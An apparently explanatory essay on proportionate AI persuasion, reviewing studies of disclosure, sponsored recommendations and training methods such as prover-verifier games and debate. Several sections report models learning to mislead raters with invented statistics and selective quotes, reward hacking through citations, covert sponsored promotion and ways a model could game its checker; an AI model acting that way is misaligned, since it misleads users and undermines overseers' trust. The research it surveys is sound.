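Under the proportion rule, the AI tries to persuade the user only as far as checked claims and earned trust justify. It might say: "The traffic table counts in favour of the charge, though it covers only mornings. Most of the studies I found are reassuring, but three aren't, and you don't know how well I choose studies. I'd lean towards the charge, but I wouldn't treat the question as settled." If the user replies that they are now certain, the AI should tell them they are too confident.

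The accuracy rule requires only that claims be true and fairly selected. Version A's thirty claims would pass if the three bad results got due weight.

An AI can follow the disclosure rule, which governs what it says, and still break the proportion rule, which governs how sure it tries to leave the user. This happens if a user skims past "you have only my word" and comes away certain, and the AI notices but lets it go. The proportion rule can waste knowledge, though. An AI that is rightly 95% sure may have to leave the user only 80% sure because this user has little reason to trust it.

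### What happens when people know the AI wants to persuade them

In August 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reported an experiment in which 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. Everyone knew that the chat came from a campaign for the policy. The chatbot used the facts-and-evidence prompt from the 2025 persuasion experiments, and that prompt also instructed it to hide its aim. It behaved the same way with everyone, and only the notices on the survey page differed.

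| What people saw | People | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary chat window | 509 | 12.6 points |
| A card and banner saying they were talking to an AI | 494 | 13.1 points |
| The same, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 497 | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no detectable difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points. At least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so few learned anything from the label. Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but the experiment suggests that this won't protect them from persuasion.

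The fuller card stated that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", named the position it would argue for, and quoted its instructions, including the order to hide its aim. It reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). People who saw it wrote slightly more messages than the control group and reported arguing back more in their own minds.

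The remaining 6.3 points may still be too much, since a campaign's chatbot can pick only favourable facts. The card disclosed the chatbot's motive but not which of its claims users had to take on trust, so it tests only part of the disclosure rule.

Costello and colleagues found no such effect in their work on conspiracy theories. They told 132 believers beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them their theory was false. Belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version. After adjustment for starting beliefs, the fall was 1.8 points smaller with the notice, with an interval from 6.1 points smaller to 2.5 points larger.

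The small sample explains some of the disagreement. If the effect had halved, the loss would have been about 5.5 points, which is within that interval, though the researchers calculated at least a 97% probability that more than half the effect survived. The two experiments' estimates differ by about 5 points, and the margin of error on that difference is almost as large, so chance could account for part of the gap.

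The notices were also very different. The conspiracy notice was a single sentence, followed by a reminder that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental". The UK card stayed on screen for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated its warning throughout the chat.

Perhaps believers also learned less from their notice, since someone who has just defended a conspiracy theory can guess that an AI will disagree. That can't be the whole explanation, because people in the UK experiment could guess which side a campaign's chatbot was on. They couldn't guess the wording of its instructions or that it had been told to hide its aim. Both results would make sense if people aren't bothered to learn that an AI is meant to persuade them but become wary when they learn that it has been told to hide this. Showing believers the fuller card before a debunking conversation would test this explanation.

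### Six cases

The table applies the rules to six cases.

| Case | Restraint | Disclosure | Proportion | Accuracy | Does best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent medical advice | Weakens the case for getting help | Fails if stated confidence is uninformative | Urges action without claiming certainty | May bury the advice in detail | Proportion |
| Contested political question | Drops the technical studies | Reveals who wants to persuade | Leaves room for doubt and for the user's values | Allows an overwhelming list | Proportion, plus disclosure of any sponsor |
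| Assistant paid to sell | Sticks to what buyers can compare | A label does little | Leaves little room to sell | Forbids underselling the alternatives, but buyers can't tell | Restraint |
| Computer-checked proof | Excludes most of the evidence for most people | Says who checked what | Allows near-certainty | Works if the AI describes the theorem correctly | Disclosure |
| Believer in a conspiracy theory | Drops much of the best evidence | Costs little persuasion | Rarely sets a limit that matters | Allows the full case | Accuracy |
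| Evidence withheld for security | Drops the warning | Says what is missing and who vouches for it | Supports precautions | Permits a true but unhelpful statement | Disclosure |

### Urgent medical advice

Suppose someone with asthma has used their inhaler four times without relief and tells an AI they plan to sleep it off. They can't check the medical reasons for going to hospital, so under strict restraint the AI could say little beyond what they can observe about their own breathing.

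An accurate answer may not be enough either. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports an experiment with 1,298 people and older models, including GPT-4o. The models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked.

Disclosure requires the AI to say how sure it is, which helps only if it is less sure when it is wrong. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that 95.6% of the chatbots' confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies they rated as less urgent. General warnings may not help much. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) showed 115 people 15 medical chats and found that disclaimers had mixed effects on whether participants would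 seek a second opinion. A tentative tone made little difference. But the chats differed in several ways, so the survey can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer.

The proportion rule does best because a person can have good reason to act without being sure. If staying at home during an emergency would be a hundred times as bad as a wasted trip, the trip is worth making once the chance of an emergency exceeds about 1%. The AI can urge the person to go now and still admit that they may be fine. To reassure them that they can stay at home, it would need to give them reason to be about 99% sure that there is no emergency.

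Few users have reason to be that sure of an AI's reassurance. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave written cases to OpenAI's health service. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. Of those 33, 28 concerned an asthma attack like this one. But it made no such mistake in 128 responses about strokes and three other textbook emergencies. A good record on strokes is therefore little reason to trust it on asthma.

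The test may have made the service look worse than it is. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out that the service had to pick one of four letters and couldn't ask questions. In that paper's tests, more natural conversations improved accuracy by 6.4 points, and the models correctly handled a diabetic emergency from the original study every time.

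Caution can also lead to unnecessary doctor visits. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the service told people to see a doctor in 65% of its responses to cases they could have managed at home. An AI that urged action at a 1% risk would cause many more such visits.

### Political questions and conspiracy theories

The congestion charge is a contested political question, and the answer depends on the user's values as well as on evidence. The proportion rule accommodates both, because it limits how sure the AI tries to make the user about the facts and gives the AI no authority over the user's values. The accuracy rule lets an AI on either side produce a long, fair-sounding list, and the user may agree with whichever list they read last.

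When a campaign runs the AI, the user's trust should depend partly on the campaign's instructions, so the AI has to reveal them. This may hurt the campaign. In the UK experiment, people who saw the fuller card found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it. They may have been reacting partly to the order to hide the chatbot's aim, which a campaign following the disclosure rule wouldn't give. But campaigns still have a motive to disclose as little as possible or to describe their purpose misleadingly, so the researchers want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit.

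A believer in a conspiracy theory may be able to check only a small part of the evidence against it. Someone who thinks the Moon landings were faked because the flag seems to wave can see in a photograph that a rod runs along its top edge. But someone who thinks the US government destroyed the World Trade Center has little reason to accept a government agency's figures on how hot the steel got, even if they can read the report. Restraint would limit the AI to evidence like the photograph.

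The accuracy rule does best here when the theory is false, because the AI is unlikely to make the believer too sure that it is false. In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 points, and only 23% of those who started above the midpoint ended below it, so most were still much too confident in their theory.

Across three experiments, the conversations reduced belief by about 10.7 points more than a control chat even among people with fairly low trust in AI, so believers weren't simply deferring to the AI. An AI can also tell believers that it is trying to persuade them, since this seems to make it only a little less persuasive.

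The accuracy rule relies on the AI to tell false theories from true ones. Some conspiracies are real, and the rule doesn't protect a believer who is right from a confident AI that has the facts wrong.

### An assistant paid to sell

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used a search page and others talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored".

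| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI with orders to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI with orders to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

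Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias, and the reported score is the average across people. The AI told to be subtle was less persuasive than the openly promotional one, but people were also less likely to catch it.

The warning and labels had no statistically detectable effect on what people chose. The estimated reduction was 5.7 percentage points, but the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 12 points. The researchers also tested the labels in a separate experiment two weeks after the first, which slightly weakens the comparison.

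A label shows which products have a sponsor, but not how the AI describes the others. The models rarely invented facts. They attached caveats to the unsponsored books far more often than to the sponsored ones, and frequently gave the unsponsored books flat, brief descriptions. These two patterns were the most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book. A buyer who checked every statement about the book they chose would have found few errors.

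The accuracy rule requires fair selection, which forbids this kind of underselling. But a buyer can't tell whether the AI follows that rule, and the seller has a reason to ignore it. The proportion rule would leave the AI with little to do, since buyers have little reason to trust a paid seller's praise.

The harm in this experiment was small. The sponsored books were no worse than the rest on average, and people who had talked to a persuasive AI were about as likely as others to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. A bad choice costs more when the sponsored product is about twice the price. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) told AI models to act as travel assistants for a site with airline sponsors, then gave them a sponsored flight costing $1,200 to $1,500 and another costing $500 to $700.

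Ten open models recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time. When the user's message asked for a neutral comparison table first, the figure fell to 1.0%. For two OpenAI models, it fell from 53.0% to zero. No human buyers took part, so these results don't show what people would buy.

Something close to the restraint rule therefore works best for a paid seller. A table of prices, times and refund terms gives the buyer claims they can check, and the seller's opinion adds little. Such a rule is unfair to products whose merits don't fit in a table, such as flights on an airline that handles delays well.

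It also fails when every product on offer is bad for the buyer. A table of three payday lenders would be easy to check but would still be poor advice. Maier and colleagues told models to promote sponsors, including high-cost payday lenders, to a user in financial distress who asked for help. The open models did so in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the two OpenAI models in all 200.

### Proofs and withheld evidence

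Few users have the skill or patience to rerun the computer check on the proof of the four color theorem. Under strict restraint, an AI could hardly use that check to convince them, although it is some of the strongest evidence anyone has. The disclosure rule requires only a sentence or two saying which part of the case rests on software and which on experts. The proportion rule allows almost complete confidence in both parts.

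Sometimes only a small group of people can check the evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They have not named the algorithms and are withholding their methods because the details could help attackers.

Two days earlier, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had vouched for a discovery affecting algorithms now in use. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid." Whitehouse said the agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. The agency's statement adds a good deal of evidence if the agency examined the mathematics itself,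 but Goldman's formula implies that it adds very little if the agency only repeated what the Americans told it.

The companies' own plans are also evidence. They are moving up the replacement of the cryptography in their own systems, which was several years away, to the first half of 2027. This is expensive, so it is stronger evidence than a press release, though outsiders can't yet see whether they will finish on time. The companies also have an interest in showing how capable their models are.

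Suppose a hospital's IT manager asks an AI whether to replace the hospital's encryption sooner. The restraint rule would let the AI cite only the older, public reasons for switching, such as the threat from future quantum computers. The accuracy rule would let it repeat the announcement without comment. The disclosure rule would require it to say that two companies and two governments report a real weakness, that none has published the evidence, and that the manager can't find out which systems are affected. That gives the manager a reason to speed up a change that Britain's cyber agency already wanted finished for the most important systems by the end of 2030, but not to tell patients that their records are exposed. Whitehouse stressed that there was no immediate threat.

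Disclosing that evidence is missing doesn't make up for its absence. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. Anthropic had published research on a theoretical quantum attack against the newer standards days before, and officials had to explain that the new discovery was separate. Naming the affected algorithms would have cleared up much of the confusion, but it would also have told attackers where to look.

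### How an AI could judge what is proportionate

The proportion rule is the hardest of the four to follow because the AI has to estimate how sure the user is, what they have checked, and how much reason they have to trust the AI on this subject. It can ask the user about the first two. The third is hard to estimate when nobody will know the right answer for years, as with the congestion charge.

*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) suggests testing how easily a model's recommendation changes. A program first asks the model the same question several times, then reorders or rewords the options. If the recommendation changes, the user shouldn't rely on it at all. The program then adds details that make the situation more specific, and finally tries related situations. A recommendation that passes every test gets the highest of four grades.

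Vardi and Sedoc tried this on 100 choices between two options. For all seven models, people tended to agree more with each other about recommendations that earned higher grades, and the link was statistically significant for six of them. The grades also carried information that the models' stated confidence didn't, which matters if chatbots are as uniformly confident as the psychiatric test suggests. But a model can be consistently wrong, and agreement among people doesn't prove that they are right.

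The program might find that the AI recommends the congestion charge however the question is worded, but only if the town has a railway station. The AI could then tell the user that its advice depends on the town having a station, which the user can check.

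## Training a model to argue in ways people can check

A developer could write any of the four rules into a model's instructions, but training shapes much of how the model argues. Ordinary training rewards replies that convince the people who rate them, and raters, like users, can check only a few of the claims.

### What raters reward

People who compare AI answers often prefer the one with more citations, even if the citations don't support it. *Search Arena* (2025) analyzed people's choices between AI systems with web search and found that irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the answer had no significant effect. Training a model on those choices would reward it about as much for adding an irrelevant citation as for adding a supporting one.

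Some raters are more careful. Users of *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing answers about scientific literature, clearly preferred correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people judging research answers preferred fewer but more diverse citations. These raters also marked an answer down when its in-text citations didn't match its reference list. But a rater can spot such a mismatch without opening any sources, and longer answers still won much more often.

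*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that models averaged 0.09 citations per answer before post-training and 1.31 after. A simple preference model, trained on answers from one family of models and tested on another, preferred the post-trained answers almost entirely because they had more citations, not because the citations looked more plausible. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), feedback training raised the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but the replies also contained more unverified claims and more paltering (misleading people with selective true statements).

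### Wrong answers that convince

The best-known experiment on this problem is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), in which Wen, Zhong and colleagues used human feedback to train models to answer questions about long stories or write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work after training than before, but the work was correct hardly more often.

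| Task and source of reward | Wrong work accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models defended wrong answers with invented statistics and cherry-picked passages. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote.

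Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and reported their findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that the software cut the stories so short that about 87% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story. Under those conditions, the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

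When the researchers gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model and let it reason first, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they removed the previously missing text again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the tests on people. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

Wen and colleagues replied that they set the limits deliberately, because real evaluators often lack information too. The 2024 figures are therefore probably too high as estimates for ordinary training. They may be a better guide to what happens when the judge can't see the evidence, as when a user opens none of version A's links.

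In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when they trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model judging its solutions. As training went on, the judge accepted more solutions while fewer of them were correct. The judge had all the information it needed but lacked the skill to assess the solutions reliably. The drop in correctness is consistent with the political persuasion experiments, where selecting for persuasion lowered accuracy slightly.

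### Prover–verifier games

Developers can instead reward a model for solutions that a weaker checker can judge correctly. In a prover–verifier game, which Cem Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021, a strong model (the prover) writes solutions and a weaker one (the verifier) predicts whether they are correct. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. Each round of training went as follows:

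1. The verifier studied a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions and learned to score the correct ones higher.
2. The prover received one of two roles at random. In the helpful role, it earned most by writing correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the sneaky role, it earned most by writing incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.
3. The prover's new solutions went into the verifier's training data for the next round, so that the verifier could learn from the tricks that had fooled it.

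The game is designed to meet two conditions. Let *h*(*x*) be the helpful prover's solution to problem *x*, and let *v*(*x*, *z*) be the verifier's score for a solution *z*, from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept).

- Completeness: for every problem *x*, *h*(*x*) is correct and *v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1.
- Soundness: *v*(*x*, *z*) = 0 for every incorrect solution *z* that any prover of the same kind could write.

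Both conditions are necessary, because a verifier could avoid rejecting correct solutions by accepting everything, or avoid accepting wrong ones by rejecting everything. Kirchner and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of the game, where the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover plays its best response, a stable outcome exists exactly when both conditions can hold. Real models meet these conditions only approximately.

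For comparison, the researchers also trained a prover solely to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became mostly unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, judged these solutions less accurately and more slowly than the untrained model's.

Over successive rounds of the game, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, those solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and far more of them were correct. This was surprising because the prover had been trained on the judgments of a small model, the verifier, and not on people's. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier with a ten-thousandth was too weak for stable training, and one as large as the prover didn't make the solutions easy for people to check.

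But the prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, by about 60% to 80%, a loss called the legibility tax. The game also produces a model that is good at cheating. In a pilot study with some design flaws, people caught fewer of the sneaky prover's errors as training went on. When Kirchner and colleagues dropped the roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, they found no significant improvement in people's judgements, even though the verifier kept learning.

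### Separating the solution from the explanation

The legibility tax may come from training one model both to get correct answers and to make its solutions checkable. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) first trained a solver only to get correct answers. They then kept it fixed and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form the verifier could check, without changing the answers. A "sneaky" translator, which knew the correct answer, tried to argue convincingly for a wrong one.

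Kim and Lee define completeness differently. Under their definition, the verifier must accept the translator's solution whenever it is correct, but the solver may sometimes be wrong. They prove that the game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts the translator's correct solutions and rejects every incorrect one.

On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translated solutions 56.9%, so translation lost almost no accuracy. A prover trained in the ordinary game got only 22.3%, but it may have done worse partly because it had to write its proof without reasoning first, as Kim and Lee acknowledge. They used small, old models. They saw the translations become shorter and better organised, but didn't test whether people found them easier to check.

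The translator keeps the solver's answer but not necessarily its reasoning, so a user might check an argument that the solver never used. This is fine for checking whether the answer is right, but it would be misleading for the AI to present the argument as its own reason for believing the conclusion.

### From mathematics to policy and medicine

Training the verifier in these games requires knowing which solutions are correct, and nobody has an answer key for whether the town should adopt a congestion charge. Kirchner and colleagues hope that training on many subjects with known answers would also help in subjects without them, but they trained on only one set of problems.

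A policy argument can also mislead without containing a mistake. In grade-school mathematics, a wrong answer usually comes from a wrong step that a careful reader can find. Paltering misleads with true statements, so a verifier that reads only the argument won't catch it, however well it has learned to spot errors.

Some medical questions have answers that can be checked, as when a biopsy confirms a diagnosis. Treatment advice is harder to grade. If 90% of patients do well on the right drug, a trainer who grades advice by its results will mark the right advice wrong one time in ten. Training could still use the questions in these subjects that have checkable answers, such as whether a study reports the figure the AI attributes to it, or whether last year's traffic forecast came true. An AI trained on those questions would probably quote and forecast more accurately, but it might not get better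 at weighing a shopkeeper's losses against cleaner air.

### Answers with quotations

Quotations make it much quicker to check an answer against its source. GopherCite, the system in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), answers a question and supplies a passage from a document it has retrieved. When the model quotes, the software restricts it to text that appears word for word in the document. The user can read a sentence or two instead of a whole page, and doesn't have to wonder whether the AI made the quotation up.

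Later systems changed what the model learns. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) trained models to quote more from trusted text in their pre-training data, such as Wikipedia, and their answers also became more truthful. *DR Tulu* (2025), a system that writes research reports, has another model split each answer into claims and judge how well the cited passages support each one. Full support scores 1, partial support 0.5, and no support 0. A claim without a citation scores 1 if it doesn't need one and 0 if it does.

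Rewarding correct answers alone doesn't seem to have this effect. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) studied citations that a model attaches to an answer it would have given anyway. It compared three search agents trained for correct answers with the models they came from, on four sets of questions. Eleven of the twelve comparisons showed no significant change in how often this happened, and in the twelfth the trained agent did it more often. None of the rewards depended on whether the cited passage had produced the sentence.

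Even an accurate quotation, like most quick checks, shows only that a source contains certain words. The words may be false, or the next sentence may qualify them. In the 2024 feedback experiment, models defended wrong answers by quoting selectively from stories, and people often accepted those answers even with the story in front of them. Quotations give readers one less reason to doubt an answer, so training a model to quote could make paltering (misleading people with true statements) more effective.

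### Using an opponent to find the weak claim

The user in version A doesn't know which of the thirty claims to check, but an AI arguing for the other side would have good reason to tell them. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or weaker model decides who is right. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. If the user will check only one thing, an opponent can help just by saying, "The whole case depends on the morning survey, and that leaves out the drive home."

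The latest results with human judges are encouraging but modest. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people answered questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half started with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the share who chose the right answer from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

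Guessing would get 50%, so people were still wrong very often after a debate. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, did better, at 65.3%, but discussing the debate with each other added nothing. Weaker AI judges didn't reliably benefit. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall may have been chance.

In an earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. People were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after talking to a single adviser. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer, only 49.3% of those who had been right at first were still right afterwards.

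However, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time, much more often than most people would expect from an AI they consult. By Rahman and colleagues' figures, people were right about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it didn't. If those rates held, a single adviser that argued for the truth about 70% of the time would match debate, and one that did so more often would do better. Debate is therefore most useful when the user has little idea how reliable the AI is.

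The opponent must also answer the argument the user has heard. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tried giving AI judges a second adviser that defended its own answer to a programming problem without seeing the first adviser's work. This didn't help the larger judge and made the smaller one worse. Asking a second chatbot about the congestion charge may likewise be less useful than asking it to criticize the first one's reply.

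Debate can also help in training. Kenton and colleagues added a critic that argued against each solution and earned the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost. The judge stayed about as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held up instead of falling. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge.

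This worked only with a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic learned to write longer and longer objections, something like a Gish gallop, and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this. Scott wanted short turns in debates with creationists for a similar reason. But a short turn can leave too little room for a good objection, such as an explanation of why takings would have risen faster without the charge.

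### An illustrative objective

A user needs to end up with an accurate belief after the few checks they will make, and none of these methods directly rewards that. The following objective does, but it is only an illustration and its numbers are invented.

The AI argues for a conclusion, and the user checks *k* claims and states their belief, *p*, as a probability. Let *y* be 1 if the conclusion is true and 0 if it is false. The trainer then repeats the conversation with an altered argument, in which someone has swapped true claims for false ones, changing as few as possible to remove most of the support. If the user becomes more confident anyway, some of the persuasion didn't depend on the claims being true. Call that part *S*. For example, if the original argument moves the user from 0.5 to 0.9 and the altered one moves them to 0.8, then *S* = 0.3. The AI's reward is

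*R* = 1 − (*p* − *y*)² − *λS*

where *λ* sets how heavily surviving persuasion counts. Apart from *S*, an AI that is 70% sure of the conclusion does best on average by leaving the user 70% sure, so the first part of the reward discourages exaggeration.

Suppose the conclusion is true, the user starts at 0.5 and makes two checks, and *λ* = 0.5. A check always exposes a false claim, which returns the user to 0.5. Version B leaves the user at 0.8, and they always check its table, which is the claim the trainer alters. Version A leaves them at 0.9, and they check two of its thirty claims at random.

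| Reply | Loss from inaccurate belief | Average penalty for surviving persuasion | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version B | 0.04 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Version A, if the case depends on one claim | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Version A, if the trainer must alter half the claims | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| No argument | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |

With no penalty, version A would beat version B because it leaves the user closer to the truth. With the penalty, version A does much worse than version B if its case depends on one claim, because the user will probably not notice that the trainer has altered that claim. If many independent claims support the case, version A does almost as well as version B, because the trainer has to alter so many claims that two checks would probably expose one. If *λ* is above about 0.64, an AI whose long argument depends on one claim does better by saying nothing, so a high *λ* pushes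 the AI towards the restraint rule.

The trainer has to know *y*, so this objective needs an answer key too. The altered arguments contain deliberate falsehoods, so only simulated users or volunteers who know that some arguments may be false should see them.

### How a model could game it

An AI could persuade people with facts that are easy to check but have little to do with the conclusion. It might say that the traffic survey ran on a Tuesday, covered eleven roads and went online in March. The user checks two of these facts, finds they are correct, and becomes 90% sure that the charge is a good idea. The user would notice if the trainer altered the facts, so the penalty is zero. When the conclusion is true, the AI scores 0.99, more than any reply in the table. People do react this way to some extent. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, for example, students trusted an assistant with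 a good record.

DR Tulu's citation reward has a similar loophole. Claims that don't need a citation get full marks for support, so a model could raise its average score by adding obvious claims. A trainer could look for this by replacing each fact with an irrelevant one that is equally easy to check and seeing whether the user is just as convinced. This test requires judging relevance, which is hard for a simple program.

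An AI could also learn to exploit its checker's habits. Training takes too many conversations for every user to be a person, so most would be simulated. If the simulated user usually opens the first two links, the AI can put its safest claims there and its doubtful ones further down. Choosing the checks at random after the AI has answered would prevent this, but the AI might still learn phrases that reassure the simulated user and mean nothing to a person. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model can serve as a checker in their protocol only if there is a known limit on how often it accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does.

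An explanation can also score well on an automatic check and still be useless. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained small models so that a simple classifier could predict a program's verdict from a model's internal state while the model wrote an explanation. For explanations of computer code, the classifier succeeded 98.6% of the time. The explanations were fluent and stated the correct verdicts, but they described unrelated algorithms.

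The swap test cannot detect omissions because it changes only what the AI said. An AI that left out the three bad towns would lose reward only if its conclusion turned out to be false. Blocking one trick may also encourage another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several misleading signs of quality, such as length and agreement with the user, so correcting one shifts the pressure onto the others. For example, an AI that is no longer rewarded for making thirty claims might still be rewarded for flattery.

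### What an evaluation would need to measure

Testing whether such training worked would take real people, whom the AI had never met in training, and questions with answers that the researchers know. The evaluation would need to measure at least the following:

- How accurate people's beliefs are before and after the conversation, with separate results for when the AI argues for a true conclusion and for a false one. An average could hide an AI that is equally persuasive either way.
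- How many claims people check when nobody tells them to, and how often they catch a false claim that the researchers have planted.
- How much of the persuasion survives when the researchers swap true claims for false ones, and when they swap relevant facts for irrelevant ones.
- Whether people check the claims that matter most, which independent experts would have to identify beforehand.
- What the AI left out, compared with a list of the available evidence that someone else has compiled.
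- How many correct answers the AI loses compared with the same model trained only for correctness.
- Whether the results hold for people with different amounts of time and knowledge. An AI trained for users who make two checks may do badly with someone who makes none.
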